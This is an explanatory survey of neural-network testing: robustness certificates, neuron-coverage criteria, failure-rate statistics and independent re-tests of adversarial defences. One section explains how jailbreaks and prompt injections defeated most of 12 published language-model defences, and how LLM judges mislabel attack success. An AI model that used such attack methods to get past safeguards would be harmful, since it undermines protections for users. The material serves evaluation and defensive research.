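A certificate holds only for the distance measure and budget it specifies. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255 for BRONet-L, a Lipschitz-bounded network. Under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 21.0%.

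These figures are compatible because an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of only 0.65 steps out of 255, which is too small for an image file to store.

Snow is much further outside the certified radius. Covering a fifth of a small photograph with white might change about 600 colour values by half their range, an L2 distance of about 12, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover it. The worst change inside the radius, however, may never occur on the road, since *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that random changes are rarely harmful unless they are large. A certified accuracy of 40% therefore does not mean that a classifier will misread 60% of signs.

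A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer. If a network confidently reads a stop sign as "yield", the certificate guarantees that it will also read slightly altered versions of the sign as "yield". Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a labelled test set by counting only correct answers, but the images a car encounters on the road have no labels to check against.

### Requirements on a coverage criterion

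Proofs about coverage concern the score itself and need no particular network. Kim and colleagues argue that any coverage criterion should meet three conditions:

- Adding tests should never lower the score. In symbols, if suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
- The same tests should give the same score in any order.
- The score should have a known upper bound, so that testers can tell how much remains to be covered.

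Original neuron coverage meets all three conditions. Once one photograph has pushed a neuron above the threshold, no other photograph can undo this, and the score cannot exceed 100%. Kim and colleagues prove with a small example that NLC, the criterion built from variances and covariances of activations, fails the first condition.

If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the mean is zero and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger suite includes both original tests and may find more errors.

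NLC's developers proposed updating the score only when new tests raise it and ignoring tests that don't. In the example, this keeps the score at 100 if +10 and −10 come first. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two arrive. The same four tests can now score 100 or 62.5 depending on their order, so the remedy meets the first condition but violates the second.

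Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test photographs 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A 5% difference in score between two ImageNet test suites could therefore come entirely from the order of the photographs.

NLC's developers had good reason to avoid thresholds. As Kim and colleagues summarise the argument, a neuron's output is continuous, and a threshold cuts it at an arbitrary point and discards the remaining information. With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 5 count as the same, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as different. The developers also wanted a score that reflects how neurons vary together and how densely their outputs cluster, since sparse regions may contain unusual behaviour. They wanted testers to have no settings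 to choose. They accept that NLC has no maximum and suggest that testers make it as high as possible.

Kim and colleagues agree that thresholds lose information and that NLC could still help generate tests or compare suites, but they object that a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. They leave open whether a continuous criterion could meet the first two conditions, perhaps by measuring the volume of activation space that the tests reach, though this could take a lot of computation and the score might be hard to read as a percentage.

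Kim and colleagues also question whether a sum of covariances captures how neurons vary together. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one test suite, the first neuron has a covariance of 1 with the second, and the second has a covariance of 1 with the third. In another suite, the first and third have a covariance of 2 and the second varies independently. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is the same for two different patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the spread of the activations as a volume. It is 56 for the first suite and 48 for the second. They concede that this still wouldn't make NLC a proper coverage criterion.

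Adding up the layers also loses information. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every reported measurement, so a tester could miss large gaps in the earlier layers.

A criterion can meet all three conditions and still not be useful. For example, the share of neurons with an activation above minus one million never falls as tests are added, does not depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%, but the first photograph already reaches that maximum. Experiments are needed to establish whether higher coverage goes with more detected faults.

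### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a car maker tests a classifier on n road signs sampled at random from real driving and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

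p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, after 10,000 signs without a failure, the car maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. The statistician Hanley described the rule in a 1983 paper on medical data, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning at 99.9% confidence when the model gives the same answer for all their noisy copies.

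The rule also gives the number of tests needed. According to the documentation of reliability, a software library for engineers, showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 tests without a failure. To show at the same confidence that a classifier misreads no more than one sign in ten million, a car maker needs to test it on about 30 million signs without a failure. A hundred cars that each pass 1,000 signs a day would take 300 days to collect that many. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million signs. If the developers retrain the network to fix the error, the count starts again, because retraining can change every weight.

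Someone also has to judge all 30 million answers. If the test oracle misses half of all failures, a run with no observed failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n rather than 3/n. Even at 95% confidence, a classifier can pass by chance. If 20 suppliers each submit a classifier whose failure rate is exactly 3/n, on average one of them will pass without a failure.

### Why chosen tests don't support the same conclusion

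According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule requires independent tests with a constant probability of failure. Road tests can easily violate independence. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 10,000 frames in under six minutes, but the car may have passed only ten signs. Frames of the same sign tend to be right or wrong together, so the car maker has closer to ten independent tests than 10,000. With ten tests, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the failure rate.

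The tests also have to represent real use, and tests chosen for coverage generally don't. Suppose 5% of the signs on the road have snow on them, and a classifier misreads 2% of the snowy signs and no others, so its failure rate is one in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 signs would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, as the rule predicts. Now suppose a tester chooses 3,000 photographs for neuron coverage and includes only ten snowy ones, because those ten activate all the neurons that respond to snow. The classifier has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of passing every test in this suite, so passing is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

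The test can also overestimate the failure rate. If half of the 3,000 photographs show snow, the tester can expect 30 failures, ten times as many as the true rate would produce. A tester who knows how common snow is on the road can correct for this by giving the snowy photographs less weight. But the tester can't do this for an image that a fuzzer has altered many times, because nobody knows how likely a camera is to record it. A fuzzer also chooses each new input according to what earlier inputs covered, so its tests aren't independent.

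The share of photographs on which an adversarial attack succeeds does not measure how often the model will fail on the road, because the altered images may almost never occur there. If the attack succeeds on none of 10,000 randomly sampled photographs, the car maker can use the rule of three to be 95% confident that it would succeed on at most 3 in 10,000 similar photographs. A stronger attack might succeed on many more, and ordinary snow might cause failures that neither attack tests for.

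## Repeated attacks on published defences

Few defences come with a proof of robustness. Developers usually report a new defence's accuracy under attack, which is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. The size of the overestimate depends on how thoroughly they attacked their own defence. Outside researchers have re-tested many published defences, and the difference between the original and re-tested scores indicates how reliable the original evaluation was.

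### Three large re-tests from 2018 to 2020

These re-tests are now old, and they describe how defences were tested at the time rather than current models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. They kept to the perturbation limit set in each paper and defeated six defences completely and one partly. The claims of the other two, both of which used adversarial training, held.

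Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none had reported such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose 13 defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and published the result for every one. Known tools were enough to show that all 13 were much weaker than claimed. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.

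Croce and Hein covered more models in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that contain no random element and measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The median difference was about four points among the 46 networks in the main results. The developers of the one network whose score AutoAttack did not lower had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, so developers can get a reliable figure for their own defence if they use enough computation.

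The large errors changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two with the highest reported robust accuracy, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%. A network with a reported accuracy of 62.5% fell only to 59.53% and ranked first.

None of these samples is random. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences for variety, so their 13 failures out of 13 can't be used to estimate the share of all defences that would fail. Croce and Hein's sample depended partly on which developers shared their models or code.

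### How a defence can hide harmful inputs

Most attacks follow the gradient towards a higher loss. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial inputs, so the attack fails even though the model is no more robust. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes.

The first is a calculation with sudden steps or numerical errors, which makes the gradient zero or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with ten digits, one for each threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, and sets a digit to one if the value exceeds its threshold. A value of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to one. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the network and replaced it with a smooth ramp when they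 calculated the gradient. The developers had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, probably because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

Randomness also makes gradients unreliable, because each calculation gives a different one. One defence randomly resized and padded every ImageNet photograph. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over the random choices.

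Gradients can also shrink or grow until they are unusable, typically when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output. If each of 20 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.1, the gradient shrinks to 10⁻²⁰ of its original size.

Some developers break the gradient on purpose. K-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which neurons stay active and make the loss jump. With adversarial training, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack, which was not adapted to the defence, reduced the accuracy of a network of this kind to 18.50%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive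 attacks can't be fully automated, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is obfuscating gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM causes more errors than an attack with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, so should do at least as well.
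- Some images survive an unlimited budget. With a budget of 0.5 per pixel value, an attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey, for which a fixed classifier has only one answer. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy then cannot exceed 10%.
- Random changes within the budget find errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors.

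Developers could have noticed some of these signs in their own results. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Against k-winners-take-all, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced it only to 32.34%.

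A tester should also increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all used 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues used 400, the loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They therefore changed the attack, because more steps along a useless gradient would not have helped.

A defence can show none of the five signs and still obfuscate its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that had passed the checklist and that adds random noise inside the network. They used 100 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the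 defence. They recommend adding this averaging to the checklist but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases.

Independent testing later became routine for image classifiers. By late 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Defences for language models

For language models, the usual threats are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Testers report the attack success rate, where lower is better for the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences. Most had been published with near-zero attack success rates, but the re-tests found rates above 90% for most of the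 12.

Attack success rates are harder to compare than robust accuracies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons do not support the conclusions drawn from them, because the rates measure different things or measure them poorly. One difference is the number of attempts allowed per request. If an attack on a model works on 1% of independent attempts, a tester who allows one attempt per request reports a success rate of 1%, while a tester who allows 50 reports about 40%.

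### Counting the attacker's compute

One attack may need far more computation than another for the same number of attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and plot the share of requests on which it has succeeded against the average number of operations spent. The curve gives the compute to 50% risk, which is the average number of operations at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

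One study tested ten language models with three kinds of attack, allowing at most ten steps per request. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of requests to the base version of Tulu 3, an open language model, but they differed in the compute needed to reach 50% risk, which was 9.2, 11.2 and 59.3 trillion operations. For the attack that needed the least compute, this figure rose to 52.4 trillion after developers trained the model on example answers, then fell to 25.7 trillion by the end of training, so the final version was easier to attack than the intermediate one.

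Some differences in these scores have little to do with how well a model refuses. One attack needed 20 times as many operations against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and the number of operations needed to run a model grows roughly in line with its size. Most of the increase would have occurred even if the attack had succeeded after the same number of steps against both models.

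Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of reasoning for image classifiers. They wrote that if two defences are equally robust and an attack takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the slower attack does not make the first more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead follow conventional computer security, which rates a system by the effort needed to break it. Both views are reasonable, because Athalye and colleagues wanted to know whether harmful inputs exist, while the effort matters to a company that wants to deter attackers with limited money. But the measured effort is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because someone may still find an attack that takes less computation. For the base version of Tulu 3, testing only the attack that needed the most computation would have given 59.3 trillion operations instead of 9.2 trillion.

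### How judges mislabel attack success

Testers can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but with a language model they have to determine whether a response is harmful, and they usually use another language model, called the judge, to do this. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that the measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, though its experiments used only fairly small models.

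*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to test judges used to classify responses as harmful or harmless. It describes attacks on four open models using 100 harmful requests. A first judge flagged responses as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these. Four other judges rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. On responses to unaltered requests, one of the four was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

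These accuracies apply only to responses that one judge had already labelled as successful attacks. The sample left out plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise. In a small study with a separate sample, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench judge, one of the four, agreed with human labels 82% of the time in one comparison and 90% in another. A second judge agreed with them 69% and 79% of the time.

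A judge can be accurate overall even when most of the successes it reports are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the harmful responses and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful responses and 95 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is only 32%.

A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that makes 1,000 independent attempts at a request has a 63% chance of being counted as a success even if the model never produces a harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction.

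The correction can only lower the number of successes, because people labelled none of the responses that the first judge had classified as harmless. The study therefore cannot show how many successes the judge missed. The human labels recorded whether the model tried to comply, so a response with useless or false instructions could still count as harmful. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, since for some requests the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

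### From attack success to failures in use

A robustness score is valid only against the attacks that testers have tried. AutoAttack reduced one network's measured robust accuracy from 68.7% to 36.45%, although the network had not changed and still classified 90.25% of unaltered photographs correctly. The re-test corrected the estimate of the network's worst-case accuracy but gave no new estimate of how often it would fail on the road.

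An attack's success rate in a test doesn't show how many attacks will succeed in real use, because that also depends on how many people try, what access they have and how much effort they make. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month on one chatbot and succeed 90% of the time, and make 10,000 on another and succeed 5% of the time. The second chatbot did far better in the test, but it has 500 failures a month and the first has 90.

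## Controlled experiments on neuron coverage

Since 2018, researchers have run experiments to test whether neuron coverage works as its inventors hoped. They have checked whether test suites with higher coverage expose more faults, and whether training a model on tests that raise coverage makes it more robust. Most found weak relationships or none, although coverage does reflect how varied a test suite is.

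### Why the early results looked good

When Ma and colleagues introduced DeepGauge in 2018, they altered test images with standard attacks, added them to the original test suite and calculated coverage again. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that coverage tended to rise on most of the DeepGauge criteria. Attacks are designed to produce images that the network misclassifies, so the increase seemed to show that coverage responds to errors.

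But the enlarged suite also contained more tests. For most criteria, adding a test can raise coverage but never lower it, so coverage would probably have risen even if the network had classified every new image correctly.

Later work fits this explanation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite studies in which coverage correlated with the number of misclassified inputs when the test sets contained adversarial examples, but not when they contained only natural inputs.

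### Harmless noise raises coverage almost as much

To separate errors from novelty, a tester needs new inputs that do not cause errors. To make this comparison for language models, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies, each as large as the original set. In the noise set, small changes to letters or words left the model's classification unchanged. In the adversarial set, attacks such as TextFooler had changed the classification. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question did not change the classification, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

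They added each set to the original texts in turn and measured how much coverage rose. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, for three transformer designs. Decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, generate text one token at a time. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, process a whole text at once, and encoder-decoder models, such as T5, combine the two.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise / adversarial | Encoder-only: noise / adversarial | Encoder-decoder: noise / adversarial |
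|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts activations outside the training range. In decoder-only models, it rose by 21.6 points with harmless noise and by 22.1 points with adversarial texts. About 98% of the apparent response to errors would therefore have occurred without any errors. In encoder-decoder models, noise raised NBC more than adversarial texts did.

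Ren and colleagues report the extra coverage from errors as 0.32% in some places and 0.28% in another. Their detailed results give an average of 0.23 percentage points across all 33 combinations of criterion and model design, which matches neither figure. All three figures are tiny, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and adversarial texts raised coverage significantly more in 16 of the 26 combinations where coverage could still change, so the difference is not pure chance. In decoder-only models, adversarial texts raised neuron coverage (NC) at the highest threshold twice as much. But a tester who adds 5,000 texts and sees NBC rise by 22 points still can't tell whether the model got all of them wrong or none.

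### Coverage and faults in natural photographs

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the inputs unaltered and compare test suites of equal size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues sampled ordinary test sets at random, drawing 60 samples at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. They used five networks and four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each sample, they measured coverage by several criteria and counted the faults it exposed, treating each cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault.

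They also checked whether the clusters behave like faults. They retrained each of two networks on 85% of the images in one cluster at a time. Before retraining, the networks had misclassified every image in all the clusters. Afterwards, they correctly classified between 55% and 80% of the remaining images in that cluster, but on average only 27% to 31% of the images in the other clusters. Images in the same cluster therefore tend to fail for a shared reason, although the clusters are not completely separate.

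Spearman's rank correlation compares the samples' ranking by coverage with their ranking by number of faults. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Using this statistic, Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated.

Their detailed results are a little more favourable to coverage. Across four pairings of network and dataset, they report 80 correlations for NC, KMNC, NBC and top-k neuron coverage. Eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 are positive, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.36. But the pattern is erratic. For LeNet-1, a small network that reads digits, the correlation between NBC and faults was −0.30 in samples of 100 images and 0.32 in samples of 200.

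These figures are compatible with a positive relationship, but one too weak to help a car maker choose between two test suites. With a coefficient of 0.3, coverage rank accounts for only about 9% of the variation in fault rank. Random samples of the same size probably have similar coverage, which makes any relationship harder to detect. A suite built for high coverage might differ more from the rest.

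Even a strong correlation in this experiment would have linked coverage only to errors on held-out photographs, not to failures on the road. The experiment also compared coverage with measures of how varied the images are, and one of those did clearly better.

### Attacks that also raise coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise coverage directly. They added a term to two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, so that the search for a harmful change also had to spread activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer. In simplified form, the Carlini-Wagner version minimises

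c · L + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ D(activations in layer, uniform)

The first two terms are those of the ordinary attack, but here L is a loss that falls as the network moves towards an error. D measures how far the activations in a layer are from being equal. For three neurons, D is large if the outputs are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and zero if they are all the same. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours equal activations.

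The researchers generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. Four of the networks read handwritten digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predicted steering angles from road photographs. A "defect" was an altered image on which the network was wrong, which made the defect rate the same as the attack success rate. The researchers divided the steering angles into 2-degree intervals, so even a small change across a boundary could count as an error.

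Eight networks, two attacks and four NC thresholds gave 64 possible correlations between coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same digit network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At the 0.2 threshold, that network's correlation was 0.76 under Carlini-Wagner but −0.16 under PGD, so the relationship is of little use for predicting attack success.

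The average attack success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. This drop is partly to be expected from any search with two goals, because a change that activates inactive neurons may not cause an error. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a goal for generating tests than against using it to score a finished suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they don't call it useless.

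Their measure of defects also counts failures instead of faults, so high-coverage suites that exposed fewer failures but more distinct faults would have scored worse.

### Unnatural and invalid inputs

A test suite with high neuron coverage may also consist of images that no camera would record. If a classifier mislabels them, a car maker learns little about how the classifier will perform on the road.

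Harel-Canada and colleagues checked this with two automatic measures of how natural a set of images looks. The Inception Score is high if a separate image network recognises each picture clearly and finds many different classes in the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and a smaller distance means more natural images. They left out the digits because both measures were designed for natural photographs. Only one of 64 correlations strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images, and 44 were in the opposite direction.

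The large PGD budgets, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 per pixel value, contributed to the problem. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, even 0.1 is more than three times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so many of the images were probably visibly damaged before the extra term had any effect.

Validity requires that the expected answer still be correct, and an image can look natural without meeting this requirement. A generator could turn a photograph of a "speed limit 30" sign into a realistic photograph of a "speed limit 80" sign. The new image would score as natural on both measures, but the old label would be wrong, and a classifier that answered "80" would appear to have failed. Conversely, a very noisy photograph may look unnatural but still clearly show a stop sign.

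Text has the same problem. Ren and colleagues excluded word swaps from their test generator because a swap can turn seeing a man with a telescope into seeing a telescope with a man. They instead used synonyms, tense changes and repeated words, which are safer but can still alter the meaning.

Raising coverage can also unbalance a test suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues started each suite with equal numbers of images from every class, then measured how evenly the network's answers to the altered images were spread over the classes. Only three of 64 correlations showed a strong link between higher coverage and more even answers, and 21 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a generator designed to raise coverage tends to push images towards those classes. For a road-sign classifier, that could mean hundreds of tests that produce the wrong answer "roundabout" and hardly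 any that produce "yield".

### Coverage and robust models

Some researchers compared coverage with the model's robustness instead of the number of errors a test suite finds. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They retrained each network three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from a different method, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

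Robustness was measured with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on the smallest input change that could make the network err, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant, which also appears in robustness certificates, limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and should be low in a robust network.

They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. For NC and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, this means the network with higher coverage was more robust in only about 36% to 42% of pairs. NC had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) was the only criterion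 that correlated positively with the CLEVER score, but the correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

This comparison is less relevant to testers than it seems, because it doesn't show whether one test suite is better than another for the same network. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network trained on a dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. A network may score higher simply because its neurons are easier to activate.

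Dong and colleagues' retraining experiment addresses this question more directly. They measured how much the adversarial examples raised the test set's coverage and how much the network's robustness changed after training on such examples. The two changes were generally uncorrelated, and the only significant relationship was negative. They suggest that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, may effectively produce a new model.

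The correlations also varied between network designs. In the GoogLeNet family, whose networks have wide layers, they were often the opposite of those in simpler designs, especially between attack properties and the gain in robustness. A correlation measured on one family may therefore not apply to another.

Shenao Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020, using DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Both teams generated images that the network misclassified, kept those that raised coverage, and added them to the training set in several steps. After each step, they retrained the network on the enlarged set and measured its quality, for example by its error rate on adversarial examples and its confidence in wrong answers.

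Yan and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Yang and colleagues added a larger network and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with a higher resolution. In both studies, coverage rose at each step, but none of the quality measures improved at every step. This criterion is strict, because a measure that got worse once would fail it even if it improved overall.

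Yang and colleagues therefore added a better control, retraining some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that did not. Both sets contained only errors, so this comparison avoids the noise problem. If the errors that raise coverage were more useful for retraining, the first group of networks should have been better. A Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, found no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so a small benefit remains possible.

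### Coverage as a measure of breadth

Supporters of neuron coverage can reply that it measures how widely a suite tests a model and was never meant to count faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage in conventional software may not correlate with defect detection either, yet programmers still use it widely to judge whether a test suite is adequate.

The evidence for this more modest claim is good. NLC's developers tested their criterion by comparing varied test suites with suites of many altered copies of a few inputs. Ren and colleagues used the same design for language models, comparing 5,000 different texts with 5,000 texts generated from a small subset, and with a larger suite generated from the same subset. A useful measure of breadth should score the 5,000 different texts highest and the 5,000 generated texts lowest.

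A second experiment varied the mix of classes. It compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from that same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Test suite | NC, threshold 0.75 | NBC |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 different texts | 83.0% | 49.6% |
| Larger suite of altered copies | 74.6% | 42.2% |
| 5,000 altered copies | 65.7% | 32.3% |
| 2,500 texts, one class | 59.0% | 39.9% |
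| 5,000 texts, one class | 67.5% | 42.0% |
| 5,000 texts, two classes | 83.0% | 49.6% |

The larger suite of copies scored below the 5,000 different texts even though it contained more tests. Noise raises coverage, but many small changes to the same texts raise it less than new texts do. The difference between the two suites of copies is less informative, because the larger one would be expected to score higher whatever its content.

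The expected order held in 44 of 55 combinations of criterion, model and type of task. Ren and colleagues write 44 of 56 in their summary, but their results contain only 55. Most exceptions had one of two causes. NC at low thresholds was often close to 100% for every suite, and the incremental version of NLC depends on the order in which the tests are run. The expected order held in only four of ten combinations for NLC, compared with 40 of 45 for the other criteria, including NC. For the mix of classes, it held in 30 of 33 combinations.

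These results suggest that a developer with a million unlabelled messages and enough money to label 5,000 could use coverage to avoid choosing messages that are nearly alike. If the messages were already labelled, counting the examples in each class would be simpler. Ren and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the results hold for much larger models.

However, a gap in neuron coverage is harder to interpret than a gap in code coverage. A programmer can read an untested line of code and work out which input would reach it, but a tester usually can't tell what an inactive neuron responds to, and so doesn't know whether the test suite lacks snowy signs, foreign signs or nothing that matters. Activations may have other uses. Ren and colleagues suggested studying whether they could help detect prompt injections, but did not test this.

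### Does coverage guidance find more errors?

Even a weak signal could help a fuzzer, because the fuzzer uses it thousands of times. Ren and colleagues tested this by generating 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals. One version of their program only altered texts at random. The other versions did the same, but if a new text raised coverage, they also returned it to the pool to be altered again.

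| Method | Altered texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria increased the share of successful texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors for the same number of texts. The study's introduction reports a gain of 3.35%, which does not match these figures. NC alone added only 15 errors, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size.

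The same pattern appeared in translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues measured how much the altered inputs lowered BLEU, a score for the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random changes and by 10.65% with all three criteria.

This is the most favourable result for coverage among the experiments on finding errors, but it has another possible explanation. As Ren and colleagues describe the two procedures, the random version altered the original texts, while the guided version could alter a text again after it had raised coverage, so guided texts could accumulate several changes. A text with three replaced words is more likely than a text with one to change the model's answer, and more likely to have changed in meaning. A fairer comparison would put randomly altered texts back in the pool equally often and have people check whether the original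 labels still apply.

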